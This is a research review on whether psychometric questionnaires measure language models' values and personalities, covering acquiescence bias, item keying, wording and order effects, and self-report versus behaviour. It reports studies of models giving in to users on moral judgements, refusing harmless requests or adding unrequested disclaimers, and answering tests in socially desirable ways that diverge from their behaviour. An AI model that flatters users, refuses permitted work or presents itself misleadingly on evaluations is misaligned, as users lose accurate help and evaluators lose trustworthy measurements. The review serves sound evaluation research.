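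The bias has a large effect on reliability, which researchers usually check before they trust a scale. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of whether items correlate with one another, of .85 to .96. Most psychologists would accept those figures as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, alpha fell to around zero or below. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −.95 for models and −.41 for people. So when models look reliable on a one-directional scale, that reliability may come entirely from the bias.

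Someone can therefore produce a particular profile by choosing which items to include. Respondent A scores 4 out of 5 for concern about nature on the forward item alone, but 2 on the reverse item alone, once the scale is flipped. Meyer and colleagues compared each model's forward-only and reverse-only profiles and found much larger shifts than in the average person. The shifts were larger for risk than for personality. Behavioural tasks can be skewed in the same way. If option B is the risky lottery in most of the problems, a model that favours the letter B will appear to seek risk.

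Size made little difference. Among the 46 open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the strength of the bias was between −.14 and −.25, and it was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4, had an average bias of 0.23 across the instruments, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. The figure of 81 to 90% describes differences across the whole panel, which is mostly small open models. The share among leading models alone could be a good deal lower, but ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate.

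Mistakes in handling reverse-keyed items can also exaggerate the problem. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) re-examined an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents. In the audit's data, the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items had already been flipped, but the models' answers had not. The audit's index also rose when a respondent answered consistently, so it was a poor measure of the tendency to agree. The audit reported a shift of 1.29 toward agreement for GPT-5.4 mini. With the models' answers flipped and a different index, the shift is 0.21 human standard deviations, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

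### Keying and centring in the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk, which they list as a limitation, so we can't assume their percentages hold for Schwartz's values. But the way the value questionnaire is built gives reason for concern.

None of the 21 items that GESIS documents is reverse-keyed. Each describes someone who holds the value in question, such as a person who wants to be rich or one who thinks people should follow rules even when no one is watching. The sample items that Rozen and colleagues print from the 57-item version have the same form. One describes a person for whom it is important "never to annoy anyone", and even with the "never", a high rating means more conformity. Reversing the scale so that 6 means "very much like me" doesn't key any item against the others, because it reverses them all. Going by the pattern in the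 29 instruments, a model's reliability figures mean least on this kind of questionnaire.

Centring, which subtracts a respondent's average over all items from each score, corrects for much of this. If a model's raw score for a value is its priority plus a constant bias, θᵥ + b, then its average over all items is θ̄ + b, and the subtraction removes the bias, leaving θᵥ − θ̄. For example, a model that would otherwise rate universalism 5 and power 3, but adds one point to everything, answers 6 and 4, and the gap between the two values is still 2. Centring assumes that the bias is constant across the items being averaged, and Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is most stable within a single inventory.

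Centring can't recover differences lost at the top of the scale. If the same model added two points to each answer, universalism would have to go to 7 on a scale that ends at 6, so the answers would be 6 and 5 and half the gap would disappear. Centring also can't correct a bias that differs from item to item, and it discards information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating can be meaningful, because people who rate many values as very important may be more guided by values in general. A model with uniformly high ratings might value many things highly or might just tend to choose high numbers, and a researcher can't tell which from forward-keyed items alone.

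Centring does support an important reply to Meyer and colleagues, that differences between models can be artefacts even when each model's own ranking is real. Suppose two models both rate nature two points above wealth, but one answers every item a point higher than the other. The difference between them is entirely bias, but they share the same ranking, which reflects the content of the items. This reply helps less with personality, because the 56 models mostly score near the midpoint of each trait once the bias is removed, which leaves little profile to defend. Values may differ from personality here, and there is direct evidence on that.

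### Answering the question the item seems to ask

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open-weight models the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and averaged the answers over both directions of the answer scale. The two versions ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of .74. The value an item targets explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers to the longer version, compared with 23% expected by chance. A habit of picking high numbers whatever the item could not produce this pattern, so the models respond to the content of the items, at least within this questionnaire.

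Song and colleagues then asked whether the same ranking appears in the text that models produce for users. They used *Value Portrait* (2025), a set of 104 real queries with five possible replies to each, including one that congratulates a couple on "tying the knot". To link replies to values, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in a value questionnaire. A reply counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who value benevolence tend to identify with it. Song and colleagues calculated each model's probability of generating each reply, averaged the probabilities for each value, and ranked the values by these averages.

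This ranking correlated only .31 with the one from the 40-item questionnaire and .28 with the one from the 21-item version. The correlations for individual models ranged from .72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −.08 for Qwen 3 30B. The consistency among items also disappeared. The value attached to a reply explained about 4% of the variation in its probability, which is what random labels would give.

Their explanation is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. When asked whether an item measured a given value, models averaged .69 and .72 on the two value questionnaires, where 1 is perfect, but only .09 on the realistic replies. The .09 figure also covers personality traits. Familiarity may contribute, since *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found stronger signs of training-data exposure for the 40-item value questionnaire and a personality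 inventory than for two other tests. A model that recognises a question about benevolence can give the answer expected of a kind assistant every time benevolence comes up.

To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their targets less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Consistency on the personality inventory, measured as the share of variation explained, fell from 49% to 24%. On the value questionnaire it fell only from 53% to 43%, in five of the eight models, and that drop could be due to chance. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gives the view more support. Tuning raised the share explained from 42% to 61% on the original value items, but left it at 45% on the rewritten ones. Tuning seems to make models more responsive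 to the names of values, or to something close to their names.

Personas also affected questionnaire answers and replies to users differently. When the models were told to answer as, for example, a person over 80 or someone on the political left, their answers to the 40-item questionnaire changed in roughly the directions in which real groups differ in the European Social Survey. The probabilities of their replies to users changed too, but the directions of these changes were on average unrelated to those human differences. The circle of values that Rozen and colleagues obtained from prompted models may likewise be something models reproduce in response to a questionnaire.

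The study is weaker evidence about behaviour than its title suggests. Song and colleagues measured the probability of fixed replies rather than having the models write their own. Every extra word lowers the probability of a text, so values with shorter replies have an advantage, but adjusting for length did not remove the gap. Even among people, the value attached to a reply explained only about 8% of the variation in how similar others found it to their own thinking, so a high correlation with any questionnaire was perhaps never likely. Still, people's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with, whereas the value labels explained none of the variation in the models' reply probabilities.

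Another way models respond to content without revealing priorities appears in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, by Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026). They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on values, personality, well-being and other subjects, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models across all 45 questionnaires. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to endorse socially desirable ones. These and other rated properties of the items explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension, so much about the dimension remains unclear.

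Training a model to deny having experiences could distort its value profile in a way that centring wouldn't fix. One portrait for hedonism describes a person to whom having a good time is important. The model may answer "not like me at all" because it denies having good times at all. Its hedonism score then drops, which lowers its average a little and so raises its centred score for nature, though its concern for nature hasn't changed.

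### Tests of prejudice and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared models' test scores with text they wrote. The researchers gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral concerns, and matched each test with a task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether white users got more prosperous ones. For morality, the models advised people facing dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

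Scores on the different tests correlated much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (.47), and models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). A tendency to agree with statements whatever they say could help produce the first correlation but is unlikely to explain the second. On their own, these results would suggest that the tests work.

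None of the tests predicted how the models behaved on the corresponding task. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores on those tests tended to show more of the bias in their writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled letters for women with phrases like "warm and generous spirit". Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but steer users by race more.

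The mismatch between broad attitudes and narrow acts, which also weakened the early studies of people, partly explains this. Agreeing that women seek power over men is quite different from choosing particular adjectives in a letter. But a mismatch should push correlations toward zero, not make them negative. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt test items trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. If so, test scores reflect how thoroughly a company has trained its model to reject openly prejudiced statements. The comparison included 16 models, after one failed to follow the task instructions, and used a single task per test. The correlations may not be negative in other models or tasks, so the absence of a clear positive link is a safer finding than the negative sign.

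### Real differences and paired choices

Response bias does not explain all the differences between models. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, five times each. They then separated the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's distinctive reactions to particular words. These distinctive reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, and a model's reactions on one quality helped predict its reactions on others. Wulff also co-wrote the study of 56 models, and together the two papers suggest that models do differ in substance but that standard inventories are bad at showing how. However, rating words is very different from ranking values, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave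 open whether these reactions predict anything a model does outside the rating task.

Paired choices handle bias better. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so a tendency to pick one letter cannot explain why their utility functions predict held-out choices so well.

Having to pick between two options does not stop a model from choosing whichever sounds better. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much nine models' personality scores shifted when the models were told to make the best possible impression instead of answering honestly. The shift was large on ordinary rating scales but substantially smaller when the models compared pairs of statements that were almost equally desirable. The answers to these pairs still largely matched the personalities the researchers had assigned to the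 models.

Okada and colleagues also warn against comparing respondents by counting how often they choose each value. Every win for one value is a loss for another, so the total is fixed, and a model can score low on care simply because it scores high on privacy. The same caution applies to the Elo ratings that Chiu and colleagues correlated with safety scores across 28 models. If the ratings add up to the same total for every model, their covariances with any outcome must add up to zero, and some values will look risky simply because others look safe.

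Few of the outcomes in the utility studies are evenly matched in this sense. A model could choose a fall in world poverty over a kayak just by knowing which answer people approve of. It would be harder to choose between a clean river and fifty new jobs that way, because respectable people disagree about which is better.

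## The view that values predict behaviour only under certain conditions

Whether a model's answers predict its behaviour might depend on how closely the questions match the task and whether the answers are still in the conversation when the task begins. This view grew out of a negative result in *The Personality Illusion*, in which Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models questionnaires on self-control and on the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists measure most often. Instruction-tuned models answered much more like people with stable personalities than the pretrained models they were built from. Their answers varied less from run to run, and their self-control scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as people's do.

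Han and colleagues then tested 12 instruction-tuned models on five tasks adapted from psychology. The models gambled in a card game, sorted words in a test of implicit bias, and judged moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them. They also rated their confidence in factual answers, which gave one score for accuracy and another for consistency. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models tended to match the human direction more often, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

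The 52% result is narrower than it seems. If more agreeable models turned out to be less sycophantic, a company that knew this could still use agreeableness scores to predict sycophancy, but Han and colleagues would count the link as going in the wrong direction. The 24% of links that were significant is well above the 5% expected by chance, although repeated runs of the same few models may inflate the figure. The safer conclusion is that human psychology does not predict whether a model with a higher score on a trait will show more or less of a behaviour.

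Their test of personas is harder to dismiss. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-reported agreeableness so much that one could nearly tell from the score which runs had the persona (coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 in a logistic regression), but it barely changed how often the model gave in to the user (−0.05 to 0.32).

### Matching the question to the act

Decades earlier, psychologists had similarly found that people's attitudes often predicted their behaviour poorly. In response, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and acts by the same four elements: target, action, context and time. For the purchasing agent, the action might be placing an order, with the lower-emission supplier as the target, this client's tender as the context and this quarter as the time. The question "Is nature important to you?" loosely specifies a target, but no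 action, context or time.

According to the principle of compatibility, attitudes predict behaviour better when the measures of the two match more closely. A review of the research found strong relations only where the measures matched in at least the target and the action. Ajzen and colleagues report that the closeness of the match correlated .83 with the strength of the relation across the studies reviewed.

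The principle requires the question and the behaviour to be equally broad. In one study, general attitudes to religion predicted most single religious acts poorly, but correlated between .61 and .71 with a total across 100 such acts. An intention can also be too broad to predict a specific behaviour well. Managers' intentions to exercise over the next 12 months correlated only .21 with how often they did a particular prescribed exercise, such as climbing stairs.

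The Theory of Planned Behaviour applies the principle to single acts. In this theory, a person's intention to act depends on whether they think the act is a good idea (attitude), whether they feel others expect it (subjective norm), and whether they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). Someone who likes the idea of skiing and whose friends all ski may still not intend to learn, because they doubt they could.

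Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with Han's, wrote 13 items on this plan for each of four tasks. In one item, the model rates from 1 to 7 whether it intends to stick to a loss-averse strategy in the card game for the next 20 rounds. The action is sticking to the strategy, the target is the cards, the context is the game, and the time is the next 20 rounds. A Big Five item, by contrast, asks whether the respondent "is talkative", without mentioning a task. The usual items on subjective norms mention people who are important to the respondent, so the team changed them to ask about an expectation "from outside myself".

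### Eleven models, four tasks and eight conditions

The experiment crosses three choices: the questionnaire (the Big Five or the one based on planned behaviour), whether the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, and the source of variation within each model (technical settings or personas). The technical settings are the 27 combinations of three short system prompts, three levels of sampling randomness and three random seeds. The personas are 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower.

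Each task came with two strategies, and the planned-behaviour questionnaire asked about one of them at a time.

| Task | What the model does | The two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a loss card wipes out the round's gains | Avoiding losses, or seeking gains |
| Sycophancy | Judges 52 moral dilemmas, then judges each again after the user takes the opposite side | Judging independently, or deferring when unsure |
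| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions, rates its confidence, and rates it again on seeing its answer | Matching confidence to accuracy, or keeping it stable |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words to social groups | Sorting without bias, or sorting fast and by intuition |

The researchers did not instruct the models to act consistently with their answers. They scored behaviour by how well it fitted the strategy in the questionnaire, then correlated this score with the ratings separately for each model.

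When the planned-behaviour questions and the task were in the same conversation, models' answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. The correlation averaged .40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which Kocielnik and colleagues call the volitional tasks because they involve deliberate choices. For the best Big Five trait on each of these tasks, it was only .06 or .07. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave a significant correlation, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those had the wrong sign.

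The comparison was not quite fair to the Big Five. When the researchers repeated the same settings in a new conversation, a model's trait scores on the two occasions correlated only .01 to .10, so the differences between its runs were almost all noise and couldn't predict behaviour. The planned-behaviour ratings had a built-in source of variation, because half were about one strategy and half about the other. With personas, openness scores became reproducible (.61), and in a shared conversation they correlated .21 with risk-taking, though the other reported trait correlations stayed near zero. When whole models were compared, those that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks. With 11 models this is only a hint, but the results don't justify concluding that broad traits can never predict behaviour.

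The planned-behaviour correlations also need careful interpretation, because they can be high even when small differences in ratings don't predict behaviour. Suppose a model rates independent judgement 7 and deference 2, and then behaves independently whichever strategy the questionnaire mentioned. Its runs form two clusters. When the questionnaire mentioned independence, the rating is high and the behaviour fits the strategy. When it mentioned deference, the rating is low and the behaviour fits poorly. The correlation across all the runs is then close to 1, even if the model behaves the same way whether it rates independence 6 or 7. Kocielnik and colleagues found clusters like these for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Only the card game showed a smooth relation between ratings and behaviour within each strategy.

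They also tested whether a bigger difference between the two ratings a model gave under identical settings went with a bigger difference between the two behaviours. Using these differences raised the correlation from .22 to .46 for risk-taking but lowered it from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy.

### What separate conversations change

For each task, the table gives the average correlation for the planned-behaviour scale that best predicted it. That scale is attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks.

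| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

The questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, most clearly for sycophancy. The models gave in to the user 0% of the time on average after a questionnaire about judging independently, 43% after one about deferring, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation.

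Even the Big Five questionnaire had this effect, although it mentions neither moral dilemmas nor card games. When it was included in the conversation, the models gave in 17% of the time and turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. A company that puts a personality test and a trial task in the same conversation would see a less sycophantic model than its customers will get.

These are effects of priming, which Kocielnik and colleagues set apart from a common cause that the model brings to every conversation. A simple model shows why a shared conversation can't separate the two. Let u be what the model brings with it and q the strategy that the questionnaire mentions. Leaving out noise,

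answer = a·u + c·q

behaviour = b·u + d·q

where a, b, c and d are the strengths of the effects. If u and q are unrelated, then

Cov(answer, behaviour) = ab·Var(u) + cd·Var(q)

The common cause contributes the first term and priming the second. A shared conversation gives only their sum, which different mixtures of the two could produce. Moving the task to a new conversation stops q from affecting behaviour, so d becomes zero and only ab·Var(u) remains. The drop in the sum is an estimate of the priming.

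What remains could have several sources. As the view that models have values predicts, u could be a priority that guides both what the model says and what it does. But u could also be two unrelated habits from the same training data, or the system prompt, which was the same in both conversations. Separate conversations are therefore a necessary control for the claim that a model's values guide its behaviour, but they aren't enough to establish it.

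Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive average correlation across separate conversations rather than within a shared one. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell from .75 to .65, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3 235B's fell from .72 to −.14.

The .53 for honesty also depends on a few models. Three of them had correlations of .86, .95 and .97, while seven were at .15 or below. The averaging method gives extreme correlations more weight because it first converts each correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which raises .97 to 2.09 but leaves .15 almost unchanged. Averaged this way, correlations of .97, 0 and 0 come to .60, although their plain average is .32. For most of the models tested, stated attitudes to honesty did little to predict how they handled confidence in a new conversation.

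These correlations are also limited in what they can detect, because the model does the task in a separate conversation without seeing either strategy. The strategy mentioned in the questionnaire therefore can't affect the model's behaviour, only how it is scored. If a model gives in 55% of the time, the same behaviour counts as a 45% fit with judging independently and a 55% fit with deferring, so the correlation mostly reflects whether the model gave higher ratings to the strategy closer to its usual behaviour. This is useful, but it amounts to roughly one yes-or-no result per model and task, repeated under 27 settings, so the margins of error around the averages are too narrow. Honesty is a partial exception because its two strategies aren't opposites, which is why Kocielnik and colleagues call their interpretation of it provisional.

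### Steadier answers, unchanged behaviour

None of the nine models that had lost the link regained it when given a persona, and for honesty the average link became weaker. The personas were meant to supply an identity that a model could carry from one conversation to the next, since the links may have disappeared because technical settings provide none. They did make the answers steadier, raising the correlation between a model's intention ratings in two conversations from .53 to .67.

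This result is less damaging than it sounds. Being a former discus thrower doesn't imply any particular way of reporting confidence in a trivia answer, so a model could play the part perfectly without changing its behaviour on the task. The agreeable persona that Han and colleagues used is a better test, because agreeableness is relevant to whether a model gives in to a user.

In people, unstable intentions are a common reason for the gap. Among students whose intentions to study over the winter break stayed steady for five weeks, intention correlated .58 with studying, compared with .08 among those whose intentions shifted. In the sycophancy tests, by contrast, what the models said about deference stayed much the same, but their behaviour depended on what else was in the conversation. Their ratings in the two kinds of conversation correlated .59, while their behaviour did not correlate (−.02).

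### Whether the conditions forecast new cases

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that answers predict behaviour across conversations when the behaviour is "anchored" in something beyond the prompt, such as training. To support this, they divide how much a model's ratings shift between the two strategies by how much its behaviour shifts. The ratio is 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for risk-taking, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. Ranking the tasks by the strength of their correlations in separate conversations gives the same order.

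Two unrelated rankings of four tasks would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24, so the match is suggestive at best. The ratio also comes from the same experiment it is meant to explain. Finally, the match ignores whether the correlation is positive or negative. Behaviour was most stable on the implicit-bias task, but the models that most firmly endorsed unbiased sorting tended to sort the words more stereotypically.

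Kocielnik and colleagues count this reversal as a success for the theory. They cite research in which people with a strong motive to suppress bias sometimes show more of it. But they also report that people's stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation, about .15 to .25. And they included the task as a negative control, for which the theory predicts no link of the usual kind. If a strong positive link on three tasks and a strong negative link on the fourth both confirm the theory, it is hard to say what result would have counted against it.

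After early failures to predict behaviour from attitudes, psychologists proposed many conditions under which attitudes should guide behaviour, and some held up. In the study of the compulsory exam, attitudes predicted single acts of protest much better among the students most affected by it (.60 to .74) than among those least affected (.24 to .42). Ajzen and colleagues call such discoveries a "mixed blessing", because each one also identifies people and situations for which attitudes predict poorly. The conditions also depend on one another. In one study, how closely people monitor the impression they make affected how well their attitudes predicted their behaviour, but only when the researchers had first asked them to reflect on those attitudes. For language models, the list of conditions already includes the wording of the questions, the conversation, the task and the particular model.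 A long enough list can fit every past result without helping researchers predict the next one.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a fairer test because it uses a new set of models and behaviours. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers formed five reliable scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same five qualities.

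The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its replies was .09. The correlation was highest for verbosity (.40), although models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words (.12). For guardedness, the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

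Noisy ratings can't explain the result for guardedness. A correlation with a noisy measure can't normally exceed the square root of that measure's reliability. Reliability was .62 for guardedness, so a correlation of up to .79 was possible. People saw consistent differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' answers did not correspond to those differences. The small number of models is a more serious limitation, since Contreras estimates that about 50 models are needed to detect a true correlation of .40 dependably.

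This may count against the conditional view, since both of its conditions suggest that guardedness should have been predictable. The items were much closer to the behaviour than the Big Five is, and caution was consistent enough for strangers to rank the models by it. A defender can answer that the items describe general tendencies and specify no context or time. That is true, but the ratings also covered replies to many different prompts, and under the principle of compatibility, a general question should predict a broad sample of behaviour well.

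Contreras's results suggest that the link also depends on who scores the behaviour. Ratings of responsiveness correlated .53 with the tested models' self-descriptions when three language models rated the replies, but .18 when people did. A study that uses models as judges could therefore report a link between self-descriptions and behaviour that human users would hardly notice.

The conditional view also does not easily explain one positive result. Chiu and colleagues found that some of the value rankings they inferred from dilemmas correlated with refusals of harmful requests. The dilemmas and the requests shared neither a target nor an action, so under the principle of compatibility one would expect very little correlation.

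Researchers can still use this view to make forecasts if they check its conditions in advance. They could measure how much a behaviour changes when unrelated text precedes the task, use only that measurement to predict which links between values and behaviour will persist in separate conversations, and then collect the questionnaire answers. Sycophancy would have failed this check. Because implicit bias would have passed, researchers would also need a way to predict whether a link will be positive or negative.

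### From intentions to values

None of this research measured values. Han and colleagues suggest using Schwartz's questionnaire in future work, and Kocielnik and colleagues tested only traits and intentions. Values, like traits, are deliberately broad, so the principle of compatibility implies that they should be poor predictors of any single act.

A rough calculation shows how poorly a value may predict an act. If the value affects the act only through the intention, the correlation between value and act is the value-intention correlation multiplied by the intention-act correlation. Suppose that an agent's nature rating correlates .40 with its intention to order from the clean supplier. If the intention predicts the order as well as intentions predict behaviour in people (.47), the nature rating should correlate .19 with the order. If it predicts the order no better than intentions predicted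 risk-taking across separate conversations (.12), the correlation should be about .05, and detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 independent observations.

Counting many acts improves the odds. If a rating correlates r with each single act, and the acts correlate ρ with one another, its correlation with the total over k acts is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With r and ρ both at .10, a rating that barely predicts a single order correlates .30 with the total over 100 orders. The gain depends on the orders having something in common. If clean purchasing is correlated across orders only because the prompts all mention emissions, the total will mostly reflect the prompts.

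Asking about the intended act instead of the value gives up much of the benefit of asking about values. A question that specifies the supplier, the tender and the quarter is useful only to an auditor who already knows which decision the agent will face, so it can't cover situations that nobody has foreseen. Where the decision is known and easy to simulate, running the task may cost no more than asking about it. The main experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, including its behavioural tasks, took about 103,000 calls to the models and cost around $200. Questions about values would be most useful where behaviour is expensive to observe and hard to specify in advance, such as a year of purchasing for clients the agent hasn't yet met, but neither experiment included a task of that kind.

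## Whether expressed values survive changes of wording, options and answer format

A model's nature rating can help to forecast a year of purchasing only if it depends more on the model than on how the question is asked. If a model rates nature at 6 when asked for its "view" but at 3 when asked for its "opinion", two researchers who used different words would predict different orders from the same model. Two studies from 2024 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how sensitive models are to such changes.

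### A political test and its critics

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the rich are too highly taxed". Respondents pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

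The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, the propositions in ten slightly different wordings. Both models stayed on the libertarian left throughout, but some changes of wording moved them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did so on 14.

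Röttger and colleagues then had both models write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. On one of those 23, Mistral agreed under all ten multiple-choice wordings and disagreed in all ten pieces of writing, so a researcher who had used only one of these formats would have concluded that the model had a firm opinion.

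No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement when the models answered in writing instead of multiple choice. Both models may tend to agree in multiple choice and disagree in writing, whatever the proposition, which would explain the switches more simply than unstable political views. Two of the researchers read a sample of 200 written answers, of which 79% disagreed with the proposition.

Later that year, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models were fairly consistent. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. For each group of questions that should get the same answer, they measured how far apart a model's answers were on average. The score is 0 if the answers never change and about .46 if they flip completely between two options.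 On related questions about one topic, Llama 3 70B averaged .19, while 84 people averaged .29. Large models were also at least as consistent as people across paraphrases.

The two results are compatible, because the studies tested different models on different topics. Röttger and colleagues ran their wording tests on GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas Moore and colleagues' conclusion applies to models with at least 34 billion. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0 on women's rights but about .4 on euthanasia, which is close to complete reversal. People were inconsistent about euthanasia too, and political tests consist largely of propositions on similarly divisive topics. Röttger and colleagues also recorded a contradiction if even one of ten wordings produced an answer that contradicted the others, whereas Moore and colleagues used an average distance, to which one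 such answer adds little.

The comparison with people probably makes the models look too consistent. Moore and colleagues used the probability a model gave to each option, but only a plain choice from each person. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% has changed its answer but is measured as moving only a short distance, whereas a person who changes their answer is measured as moving the whole way. Using probabilities may also help explain why pretrained models without assistant training looked more consistent than the assistants built from them. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that when the prompt changed, most of these pretrained models shifted their probabilities less than the assistants did but switched their top answer more often. They spread probability so evenly over the options that a tiny shift was enough to change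 the top answer.

### Wording, order and labels

Rewording a question changes a large model's answers somewhat, but less than changing the deployment context does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* had Llama 3.3 70B rank 15 countries on various traits. New wording significantly moved 8.9% of the countries' positions, compared with 35.6% for a new deployment context. Rankings on subjective traits still had an average correlation of .92 between deployment contexts, and rankings were about three times as stable between wordings.

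Researchers usually deal with sensitivity to wording by averaging over several paraphrases, but a paraphrase can change the question. A model asked to reword "How important is protecting nature to you?" might return "Should we protect nature?", which no longer fits the answer "very important". *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) guards against this by showing the rewriting model the fixed answer options along with the question, then asking a model whether those options still make sense as answers to the new version.

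The order of the options affects nearly every model. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 versions of open-weight models the same choices in both orders. Position had a significant effect in all 18 versions with enough usable answers. Ten leaned toward the first option and eight toward the second, and the share of first-option choices ranged from 39% to 66%. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant lean toward one position. Labels also need to be swapped between the options, because a model may favour the letter A wherever it appears. Models that are sensitive to one kind of change also tend to be sensitive to others. Across the models that Shen, Singh and colleagues tested, how often answers changed under new prompt styles correlated between .65 and .93 with how often they changed under new orders and labels.

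Larger models also did better in that study, but they are still affected. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in answers was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data (.114).

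This standard is strict, because .114 is only about a third of one step on a four-point scale. A shift of that size would hardly matter when testing whether a model expresses any concern for nature, but it would invalidate a claim that the model's values are closer to Germany's than to Mexico's, which is the kind of claim Khan and colleagues set out to test.

In a second experiment, the same models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preference on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but an applicant and an employer may reasonably want different things from a letter, so not all of that shift is error.

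### Language, role and sampling

Many uses of value scores, such as finding which of ten models is the most concerned about nature, require only a ranking. A ranking can stay the same even when every score changes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate options. Half contrast obedience with personal freedom and equality ("emancipative" values), and half contrast religious with secular outlooks. A model's score is the share of its choices that are emancipative or secular. The study tested twenty models in English, and eleven of them also in Russian and at a second sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

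| What changed | Rank correlation, emancipative | Rank correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | .97 | .99 |
| Language | .90 | .79 |
| Topic | .59 | .41 |
| Role | .65 | .35 |

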